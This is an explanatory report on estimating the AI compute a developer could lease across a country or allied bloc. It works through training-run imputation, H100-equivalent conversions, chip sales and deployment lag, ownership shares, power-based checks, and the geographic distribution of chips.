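# Estimating the AI compute a developer could lease across a country or a bloc of allied countries

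## What is being estimated, and why look beyond one company's cluster?

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Its developer can copy that file to any datacentre with suitable chips and run it there, and the same chips can work on many requests at once. The number of copies of a very capable model that could run at the same time therefore depends on how much computing capacity, or compute, the developer can access and how much each copy uses. Forecasters want this number because the model's effects depend on it. A few thousand artificial researchers would enlarge one scientific field, while a hundred million artificial office workers, each as productive as an average American, would add about three-quarters to the US full-time workforce, which was 135 million in 2024.

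Forecasts of this kind usually start from one company's cluster, the linked chips on which it trained the model. But a developer whose model is worth running widely could try to lease far more chips than that, from datacentres across its own country or a bloc, meaning a group of countries whose datacentres it could lawfully and practically use. How much compute leasing would add is harder to estimate than the size of a cluster, because no public register lists the world's AI chips with their locations, owners and tenants.

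### From a training run to a number of copies

Stewart Hunter and Taylor, in *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post written for a course on AI governance, reduced the problem to a division:

available compute ÷ compute per copy = number of copies

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do without supervision. The division works equally well for a less capable model. Both of its terms are rates, measured in FLOP/s. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and it measures an amount of work, such as the work of training a model. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip or a datacentre does that work. Researchers write these large quantities with an exponent, so 9.70e26 means 9.70 × 10²⁶.

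To estimate the first term, Stewart Hunter and Taylor used training-run imputation, which means deriving a developer's capacity for inference (running a trained model to produce output) from the compute it used to train the model. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies of the model. The steps for a model trained in 2026 are as follows.

1. Take the total training compute. The authors ran Epoch AI's published code for projecting the growth of training runs and got 9.70e26 FLOP. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.)
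2. Assume a duration. They chose 100 days, a common length for large runs, which is 8.64 million seconds.
3. Divide the first by the second. The result, 1.12e20 FLOP/s, is the average speed at which the cluster must have worked.
4. Divide again by the compute per copy. If one copy needs 1e15 FLOP/s, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate for matching the human brain, the cluster can run about 112,000 copies.

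The last step is by far the least reliable. Another method in the paper gives 31 million copies for the same year. It scales up from ChatGPT's traffic and assumes that output costs no more to produce as models grow.

The projection in the first step has held up well. In December 2026 Our World in Data listed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, as the model with the highest estimated training compute. Its estimate of about 9.4e26 FLOP is around 3% below the projection. So close a match is partly luck, because the underlying estimates, which Epoch AI produces, are uncertain. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives error margins ranging from a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative. The single cluster has a real example in Astra, which OpenAI told reporters it had trained on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas,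 according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Imputation needs only two inputs, but both can mislead. If the 2026 run had lasted 50 days, the same total compute would imply twice the hardware. A developer's largest training run also uses only some of its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. Epoch also found that in 2024 most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Stewart Hunter and Taylor allowed for some of this by doubling their count in the case where training stops. Even so, a company's whole fleet can be several times what one run implies.

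### The case for a wider count

Under the heading "Multinational Compute", Stewart Hunter and Taylor considered a larger numerator that included leased compute. They reasoned that if running AI pays well, datacentres around the world may lease capacity to AI developers, and that inference can run on older chips than training requires. A US company that built AGI might then buy compute across the United States and in Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, the European Union and other developed economies. They set this larger count aside for two reasons. First, a company would be competing fiercely with other firms for chips, so it would be unlikely to get easy access to compute it had not built itself. Second, a government that built AGI would plausibly impose security strict enough to keep the model off any machine outside the project.

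The first reason fits today's industry poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, so leasing is already their normal way to grow. Competition still limits how much compute any one developer can lease, though how tightly depends on whether a developer with a much better model could outbid the others. Governments may rule out some datacentres on security grounds and leave others open.

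Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. By this estimate, counting only OpenAI's compute would leave out at least 85% of the total. However, much of the remainder is under long-term contract to other customers, so not all of it is available.

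Stewart Hunter and Taylor did suggest a way to go beyond one cluster, which was to multiply the number of copies by the number of AGI projects. The multiplier would be two if China and the United States each have a project, or three if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all succeed. This adds more clusters of the same type but still leaves out the chips that no leading developer uses. In reply to a reader, one of them agreed that it would be interesting to estimate the in-between case of a large share of the compute in the US and allied countries.

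### Units: chips, H100-equivalents and watts

Five families of AI chips make up the large majority of the world's supply: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend. They differ so much in speed that counting chips is a poor way to measure capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them all to a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them are 2.3 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100e.

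Peak speed here means the manufacturer's rating for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers now commonly use for inference. An H100 is rated at just under 2e15 operations per second, so the imputed 1.12e20 FLOP/s would equal about 57,000 H100s at full rated speed. In practice it would take more, because no training run keeps its chips at their peak. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy for this sort of reason. During inference, a chip often spends its time waiting for data from memory, so two chips with the same H100e rating can produce quite different amounts of output.

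Electrical power is a second measure, useful because companies often announce a datacentre's size in megawatts or gigawatts without giving the number of chips. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.7 million H100e, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. The conversion depends on what the power figure covers. A datacentre typically draws about twice the combined rating of its chips, since servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's figure covers only the computing equipment; if it covers the whole facility, the estimate falls by up to 30%. The power needed per H100e also falls over time as newer chips do more work per watt.

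### Who owns the datacentres

Most AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest datacentre fleets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five American hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held over 70% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that Google alone held about a quarter. Specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. A few developers have bought their own chips, including xAI, now part of SpaceX, which owned most of the compute it used. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's total, not counting smuggled chips or the capacity they rent abroad.

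Knowing who owns a chip is only a partial guide to whether a developer could lease it. A hyperscaler can use the same kind of chip for paying cloud customers, for its own AI laboratory, or for products such as search and ad ranking, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the relative size of these uses as "quite unclear". Compute that an owner keeps for its own products is captive, meaning that outside developers cannot lease it, even when the owner also runs a large cloud business. Some capacity could also be counted twice, because Microsoft rents some from specialist clouds and leases it to its own customers. American hyperscalers commonly build abroad, so an owner's nationality does not establish where its chips are, and Epoch AI's ownership figures do not cover location.

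### Six counts, each smaller than the last

To get from the world's chips to the output of one developer, an estimator has to narrow the total in stages.

| Count | What it covers | What drops out at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | All AI chips sold to date | |
| Operational compute | Chips with power, in use in datacentres | Chips in transit, in storage or awaiting installation |
| Compute inside the bloc | Operational compute in countries that the developer could lawfully and practically use | Datacentres in rival or closed countries |
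| Leasable compute | What an outside developer could rent, now or when existing contracts end | Captive compute |
| Obtainable compute | What one particular developer could secure | Capacity that competitors win or security rules forbid |
| Inference | The output that the obtainable chips would produce | Speed lost to memory limits, idle time and other inefficiencies |

The gap between the first two rows comes from the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first day of operation. Written as a formula, with *S* for the installed stock in H100e, the first five rows become

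obtainable compute = *S* × *r* × *b* × *h* × *d*

where *r* is the share of the stock that is running, *b* the share of running compute inside the bloc, *h* the share of the bloc's compute that is for hire, and *d* the share of the compute for hire that one developer could get. Each share applies to what the previous one has left. A worldwide figure for *h* would be wrong if, say, owners in the bloc rented out more of their chips than owners elsewhere. Every count also needs a date, since the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

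Multiplying the estimates compounds their errors. Epoch AI gives most of its chip-sales estimates a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction, and the four shares are unlikely to be known more precisely. If each share is off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 2.25. If all four are off in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of about 5. An estimate of leasable compute is therefore of little use without a range.

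The final row is measured in tokens per second instead of chips. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, and a model produces its output one token at a time. Capacity in tokens depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second from one large open model when each request was short, but only 500 million when each request included a long document's worth of input. Token output also doesn't rise in proportion to the chips' rated speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, grew 4.6 times while the chips' total rated speed grew only 2.6 times. Dividing total tokens per second by the rate at which one copy of the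 model produces them gives the number of copies, which brings the calculation back to the 2024 formula.

### Which count to use

A developer looking for customers needs the fifth count, along with a price and a delivery date. Chips that become available when someone's contract ends in 2029 can't support sales next quarter, and outbidding others for chips is pointless if customers' fees won't cover the rent. Older chips may be good enough if they run the model at a speed customers will tolerate.

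Suppose instead that a government wants a model to work on an epidemic or a large cyberattack. It may have legal powers to make owners free up their machines, in which case captive compute matters as much as compute for hire, and the estimate would naturally start with all operational compute in the bloc. But those powers normally apply only within the country's own borders, so access to compute elsewhere in the bloc depends on what allies agree to. Officials would also exclude any site they did not trust with the model weights, the stored numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

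Who holds the lease matters much less to someone forecasting the effect of AI on the economy. If two companies have models of similar ability and one takes a datacentre from the other, roughly the same amount of work gets done. This forecaster can skip the fifth count and look at all the compute that could run capable models, whoever rents or owns it. It is hard to guess how much of that compute will move from its present uses. Google and Meta, for example, run large recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. These systems earn a great deal of money, and the companies will use those chips for a general-purpose model only if it earns more.

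## How many AI chips exist, and how many are running?

Any estimate of leasable compute starts from the installed stock, *S*, which nobody publishes. Chipmakers report revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips they sold, so researchers have to estimate sales from revenue. The most detailed public estimate, by Epoch AI, is that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running, but the evidence for that figure is much weaker.

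### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, and its accounts are the most informative. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales dataset starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports for "compute", which covers chips and servers but not most networking equipment. This revenue came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. The *Methodology* splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales, and then divides each model's revenue by its average price, pieced together from press reports and analysts' estimates.

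In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about $23.27 billion worth of B300s, the newest chip it sold that year, at an estimated average price of $43,000. That is about 541,000 chips. Each has about 2.53 times the rated speed of an H100, so together they are equivalent to about 1.37 million H100s.

$23.27 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100e

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 461,000 to 638,000 chips for this entry. Much of the uncertainty comes from the price. Nvidia sells some chips singly and others built into servers, so its revenue per chip includes a varying amount of other hardware. If the true average price was $49,000, the top of the researchers' plausible range, the count would be 12% lower.

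Nvidia has provided one direct check on the revenue model. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell, not counting sales to China. His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. The revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, so it is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. If each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e, these errors partly cancel and the model's total is about 7% below Huang's, which is close for a method that depends on second-hand prices.

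Google's TPUs take more guesswork because Google designs them for itself and doesn't disclose how many it has. Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture, had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for 90% of that portion, or about $12 billion. The price estimate combines the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging with Broadcom's likely profit margin. A seventh-generation TPU costs about $5,000 to make, which suggests that Google pays around $12,000. Outside estimates of the price range from $8,000 to $13,000. Epoch AI puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

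Indirect estimates of chip numbers can be far off. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on satellite images and company statements about two large campuses. Amazon then announced in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records the correction, which removed about 730,000 H100e, or nearly 4% of the world total. It also records a 36% increase in the estimated compute of Google's TPUs. The estimated number of TPUs rose only 5%, and almost all of the increase in compute came from new assumptions about which generations Google was buying.

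The remaining families are smaller. AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and ordinary server processors together, so the AI chips' share is partly a guess. Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates to get about 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips in 2025. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely within China. The dataset also includes Cambricon, a Chinese designer that sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of an H100's rated speed.

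Together these add up to the 20 million, more than half of which the chipmakers sold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a lower total of "more than 15 million", but it dates from January 2026, when the Nvidia data ran only to October. The stock has grown a lot since the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, and the computing power that all chipmakers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If total 2026 sales grew at that rate, the stock would reach roughly 45 million H100e by the end of 2026. The shares below are for the end of 2025, the latest date for which Epoch AI has published a breakdown by owner.

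### Sold but not yet running

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. As Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, the assembler still has to build the server and ship it to the datacentre's owner, who then needs weeks or months to install it and bring it online.

The best evidence on this deployment lag comes from CoreWeave. In May 2025 it told investors that it started earning money from hardware about three months after taking delivery. By the end of the year it was installing chips "within weeks" of getting access to a finished building. CoreWeave has a strong reason to hurry, since idle chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each tie up billions of dollars. Its figures leave out any time the chips spend with a server assembler.

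To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI assumes that the chips running on a given date are those sold by some earlier date. With a one-quarter lag, the compute running at the end of 2025 is everything sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e, which makes *r* 0.8 in the formula for obtainable compute. With a two-quarter lag, it is about 12 million, and *r* is 0.6. A five-week lag, which Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave in late 2025, would exclude less than half of the fourth quarter's sales and give roughly 18 million, or an *r* of about 0.9.

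A delay of three months can idle a fifth of the world's chips only because sales are growing so fast. If the stock multiplies by *g* each year and the lag is *L* years, then

*r* ≈ *g*^(−*L*)

With *g* = 3 and *L* = 0.25, this gives 0.76, close to the 0.8 above. If the stock doubled each year instead, the same lag would leave 84% of it running. Before using 0.8 for a later year, an estimator should check how fast the stock was growing.

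Applying the same lag to every chip also excludes some that were already running. Amazon described its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips as "fully subscribed", which suggests that customers were using them. These chips amount to less than 1 million H100e, so correcting for them would change the estimate only slightly. A shortage of power or finished buildings could easily lengthen the lag, which would change the estimate more. Sixteen million H100e is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 12 to 18 million.

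### Dividing the stock among owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership dataset assigns every TPU to Google, every Trainium to Amazon and every Huawei chip to Chinese owners. Nvidia's chips are harder to divide among owners because the company discloses only that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its datacentre revenue. The *Methodology* therefore uses analysts' estimates of each customer's share, which for 2025 are about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

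They adjusted some of these shares to fit the companies' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11%, but that would mean the proportion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia fell in 2025, while Meta was investing heavily in AI. Hyperscalers also get discounts of perhaps 5% to 10% compared with smaller clouds. If their discount is *d* and their combined market share is *h* (unrelated to the *h* in the formula for obtainable compute), each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar, or 3% to 6% more for a 50% share.

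By this method, Epoch AI found that the five American hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. xAI had about 550,000 H100e and CoreWeave had about 850,000, including chips it had not yet installed. Together, these two companies held about 7% of the total, and Chinese owners held about 5%. The remaining 17% or so, somewhat more than 3 million H100e, belonged to owners not listed individually in the dataset.

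This "other" group is probably mostly specialist AI clouds, of which there are dozens. It also includes private companies, scientific laboratories and what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies usually own. Sovereign projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's datacentre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources. The group therefore matters more to a count across allied countries than its size suggests.

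Each step has its own errors. Most of the analysts' estimates of each owner's share date from 2024 or early 2025, and they may be out of date because Nvidia's sales, measured in H100e, nearly tripled in 2025. Nvidia also changes its categories from quarter to quarter. Its "large cloud service providers" seem to exclude Meta, while its "hyperscalers" seem to include it. This is inferred from context, and a wrong reading would move several percentage points of Nvidia's sales from one owner to another.

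Smuggling could have a larger effect. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. These chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded their sale. Counting them as Chinese would raise China's share from about 5% to between 7% and 13%. Most would have to be subtracted from the "other" group, since smugglers appear to have worked mainly through server assemblers and small Asian clouds. At the top of the smuggling estimate, that group would shrink by almost half.

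The rule that assigns every TPU to Google no longer holds for 2026. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive told analysts in September that the company was shipping TPUs for Anthropic. An estimator who still used the rule would overstate Google's holdings and miss some chips that a rival developer already controls.

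### Checking the count against electricity

The number of chips can also be estimated from electrical power, without relying on Nvidia's prices, if we know how many watts each installed chip accounts for. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Including its share of the server's other components, such as processors, memory and fans, brings that to 1,275 watts, and Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment outside the server. The result, 1,454 watts, is the chip's IT power. Whole-site power is higher because it also includes cooling and the losses in delivering electricity to the servers.

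CoreWeave's disclosures support the figure calculated from server specifications. During 2024 the company added 197,000 chips, virtually all of them Hoppers, and 290 megawatts of capacity. That is 1,472 watts per chip, within about 1% of the calculated figure. The match also suggests that CoreWeave reports IT power, since whole-site power would be noticeably higher.

| Chip | Rated power | IT power when installed | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
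|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 700 W | 1,472 W | 1.00 | about 680 |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 2,080 W | 2.53 | about 1,210 |
| B300 | 1,400 W | 2,258 W | 2.53 | about 1,120 |

A megawatt of Blackwells holds over one and a half times as many H100e as a megawatt of Hoppers, so converting power into compute requires knowing the mix of chips. OpenAI's fleet reflects this change, rising from about 500 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023 to about 900 two years later, as calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.

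When a company discloses only megawatts, analysts usually assume it bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the example of a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of 1,500-watt and 1,000-watt chips. A customer that added 100 megawatts would have bought 40,000 of each, with the 1,500-watt chips using 60 megawatts and the 1,000-watt chips using 40.

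CoreWeave had 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, which gives about 781,000 H100e in operation under this approach. Its revenue provides a further test. If customers rented 80% of the available hours, at $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell, a fleet growing to that size would have earned about $4.9 billion over the year. CoreWeave earned $5.1 billion.

Epoch AI's comparison of CoreWeave with the Stargate datacentre in Abilene, Texas, is also less convincing than it looks. It estimates that Abilene, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, had 510,000 H100e on 590 megawatts of IT power in March 2026, or 864 per megawatt. Applying that ratio to CoreWeave gives 734,000 H100e, 6% below the main estimate. But Oracle equipped Abilene with Blackwells, while CoreWeave still had many Hoppers, so the two ratios should differ. At 2,080 watts per B200, Abilene's 590 megawatts would support about 717,000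 H100e, 40% more than the estimate for the site. Perhaps its power supply was ahead of its chip deliveries. Whatever the reason, an estimate from power alone can be 40% too high even when the type of chip is known.

The check is even weaker worldwide. The chips in the January 2026 total had a combined rating of over 10 gigawatts, so their sites would need more than 20 gigawatts to run them all. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's worldwide power draw at "tens of gigawatts", comparable to that of New York state. The two figures are consistent, but the second is too vague to reveal a 50% error in the chip count.

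### Chips outside the count

The dataset leaves out several chipmakers, whose chips Epoch AI believes make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute in total. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of chips it designed itself, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq also make AI chips and publish little about their sales. The omitted share may soon exceed 10%, since Broadcom started shipping OpenAI's first chip in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

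Consumer graphics cards are also missing. They can run small models, but close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue now comes from datacentres, so even a complete count of its other chips would add little. Consumer cards are scattered among individual buyers and poorly suited to large models, so they are nearly irrelevant to a developer looking to lease capacity.

Retired chips make the dataset overstate the stock, because it keeps every chip sold since 2022. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, so owners may already have scrapped some of the oldest. In the quarterly entries, Nvidia and Google chips from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had discarded them all by the end of 2025, the stock would have been only 8% smaller, which is a rough upper limit on the effect. Retirements will matter more if sales level off.

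### What an H100e does not measure

Even a perfect count in H100e would measure only the chips' peak speed, leaving out memory, which buyers pay more for. The H100 and H200 count equally, although the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141. The B200 and B300 also count equally, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more.

A chip's H100e rating can differ greatly from its value, as the price of Nvidia's H20 shows. Nvidia designed the H20 as a slowed-down chip to comply with US export controls on China. It counts as only 0.15 H100e but sold for about $12,000, or $80,000 per H100e, while an actual H100 cost about $25,000. Some of that premium reflects how few legal alternatives Chinese buyers had, but the H20 may also have been much more useful than its peak speed suggests.

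The speed ratings also vary in reliability. Huawei has not published an 8-bit figure for its main chip, the Ascend 910C, so the researchers assume it is double the 16-bit figure. They take the rating for Cambricon's chip from a news article.

Epoch AI notes that conversions to H100e are most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. A developer leasing chips to run copies of a finished model would use them for inference. Li found that capacity for agentic work grew much faster than total rated speed, which suggests that the newest chips do more of this work per H100e than older ones. Estimating output therefore requires knowing which generations make up the stock and converting each one separately.

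## Which countries hold the chips, and which count as one bloc?

Of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, probably about 72% were in the United States, 10% in China and 18% in all other countries. These shares determine *b*, the fraction of the world's running compute inside a developer's bloc. They also limit what a US developer can gain by leasing abroad. Even if it could lease in every country except China, it would have only about a quarter more compute to draw on than in the United States alone.

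### Soil, ownership and law

A country's compute can mean the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own anywhere, or the chips its government can legally control. Suppose an American cloud company runs 100,000 H100e in Japan, while Japanese companies own 50,000 there and another 20,000 in Singapore. Japan then has 150,000 H100e on its soil, but its companies own 70,000. Its government might control 170,000, since it can regulate any site in Japan and give orders to Japanese companies abroad. The United States can also give orders to the American cloud company, so adding the totals under each government's control would count that company's 100,000 twice.

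Parts of the AI supply chain are often located in one country and owned by companies from another. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country takes part in. Swiss companies are linked to nine, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, but four take place in Vietnam. According to the report, neither a company link nor a location is enough to establish government control.

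Location is the best basis for *b*, because each chip is in only one country and the shares add up to 100%. Location also matters for access, because a government with physical jurisdiction over a datacentre can enforce its rules there and manage who uses it, as the OECD points out in *The geography of AI compute*.

Grouping countries into a bloc removes some of the ambiguity. The American cloud company's site in Japan counts as part of a US-Japanese bloc under any of the three definitions. A US-owned site in Malaysia with a Chinese tenant is harder to assign to a bloc.

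### Counting clusters one by one

The most direct way to locate chips is to list the datacentres that hold them. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of AI training runs for large clusters. They found about 500 from 2019 to early 2025 that were each on one campus and had at least 1% of the speed of the largest cluster at the time. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance in their dataset and China about 15%. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, reported nearly the same shares for May.

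The same study gives 850,000 H100e for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. The US total is nearly eight times China's, but the percentages imply a ratio of five. The ratios differ because the percentages compare speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, while the H100e figures use the most compact number format each system supports. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a chip without an 8-bit mode counts for half as much in H100e as it does in the 16-bit comparison. In H100e, the United States has roughly 80% of the total and China roughly 10%.

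These clusters made up only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute, and coverage varied by chip type and company. The dataset included at least 20% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It had 43% of Meta's H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. The method therefore misses most of the chips belonging to Google, the largest owner.

The gaps could bias the country shares in either direction. Governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do, which probably inflates the share of European countries with large public supercomputers. The minimum size, about 2,000 H100e by March 2025, probably inflates the US share, because it excludes small sites, which companies may place near their users in many countries. Leaving out a single large cluster can also change the shares noticeably. Without xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which accounted for 200,000 of the 850,000 H100e in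 the US total, the US share would drop from about 80% to 75%.

Pilz and colleagues checked their coverage of China against a national total from the market research firm IDC. Their dataset included 10% of China's 16-bit capacity at the end of 2023 and 20% a year later. Both figures are within the range they estimated for their coverage worldwide, which supports the comparison between China and the United States. But the change in coverage makes the dataset unreliable for trends. It shows China's capacity growing 3.5-fold in 2024, while IDC's total grew only 1.7-fold. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Pilz and colleagues found no similar total for any other country, so they could not check the shares of Japan and the European states in the same way.

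Epoch AI's version of the table has separate columns for a cluster's country, owner and users, so it can support more than one definition of a country's compute. It also lists planned clusters, which an estimator has to remove. One of these, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030, is roughly rated at 20 million H100e, as much as the world's installed stock at the end of 2025. Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project on the same campus, has its own entry, so adding the two would count part of the site twice.

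### Following chips through customs

Researchers can use trade records to count chips whose owners don't disclose them. Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips must cross a border to reach a datacentre. In October 2026 Epoch AI released an explorer that combines customs records with estimates of China's domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

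The US share is growing. The United States took 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the explorer, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Its share at the end of 2025 must therefore have been lower than 72%. If chipmakers sold about 10 million H100e in those six months, as the sales trend suggests, the calculation is

(30 million × 72% − 10 million × 78%) ÷ 20 million ≈ 69%

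Epoch AI earlier estimated about 75% for the end of 2025, according to the same news report. The 72% figure is midway between the two and is a reasonable central estimate.

Customs data should include the TPUs and small sites that are missing from a list of known clusters. The main weakness of customs data is that chips can move again after a country records their arrival. For example, chips that smugglers send on to China may still be counted in the country they passed through.

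The five American hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave together owned about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If 69% to 75% of the world's compute was in the United States, then as a rough estimate these companies had at least 3% to 9% of it, or 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, in other countries. The true amount is probably higher, because some of the chips in the United States belong to other owners. A developer leasing in Europe or Asia will often rent from the same companies as at home.

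### Which cloud regions have AI chips

Neither the cluster data nor Epoch AI's summary of the customs data shows how the remaining 18% divides among individual countries. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed for the OECD, that covers many of these countries but can't measure quantities. The researchers start with cloud regions, the named locations where cloud companies offer services to the public, and use the companies' websites and customer menus to find which AI chips are available in each. The full method covers nine companies, which receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services.

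A 2023 pilot study of six companies found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, including 101 regions in OECD member countries. Thirteen members hosted chips capable of training advanced models, and four others hosted only chips suited to running them. More than half of the members had no AI chips in the regions studied.

The regions are spread far more evenly than the chips, and each region counts once regardless of its size. Almost half of the regions were outside the OECD, although the United States alone holds about 72% of the world's AI compute.

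The OECD has since automated the method. The newer version queries seven cloud companies' systems and records results for each availability zone, a subdivision of a region containing one or more datacentres. It sorts chips into four tiers by their usefulness for AI and gives each zone the tier of its best chip, so a zone with a single B300 server ranks the same as one with 100,000. The top tier includes both the A100 from 2020 and the B300, which is about eight times as fast. The seven companies don't yet include Oracle or CoreWeave, two of the most important companies leasing compute to AI developers.

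A developer looking to lease can still use the OECD data to rule countries out. If none of the large cloud companies offers a suitable chip in a country, any compute there is probably in private use or belongs to a smaller provider. But the data can't show whether a country with suitable chips has a thousand or a million of them.

### Europe's share

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on Europe's future with AI, uses a database of existing and announced AI datacentres of at least 10 megawatts, compiled from press releases, trade publications, newspapers and Epoch AI's cluster table. It puts Europe's current share of world AI compute at roughly 5%, down from the 6% to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Five percent of the 16 million H100e in operation would be about 800,000. Most European capacity is now in the Nordic countries.

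The forecast puts Europe's capacity at about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a steady 5% share. It puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the world would reach 66 gigawatts by the end of the year, and Europe's share would be only 3%. Either Europe's share is falling quickly or the database is missing some capacity. The database doesn't track ordinary datacentres, which may contain some AI chips, but some announced projects may also never open. A range of 3% to 7% allows for these possibilities.

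*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share below 5%. It adds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI datacentres together seem to have less computing power than one campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. This is only weak confirmation of the 5% figure, because *The Compute Coalition* and Europe 2031 both rely partly on Epoch AI's data. They also cover slightly different areas, since Europe 2031 includes the United Kingdom and Norway, which are outside the European Union.

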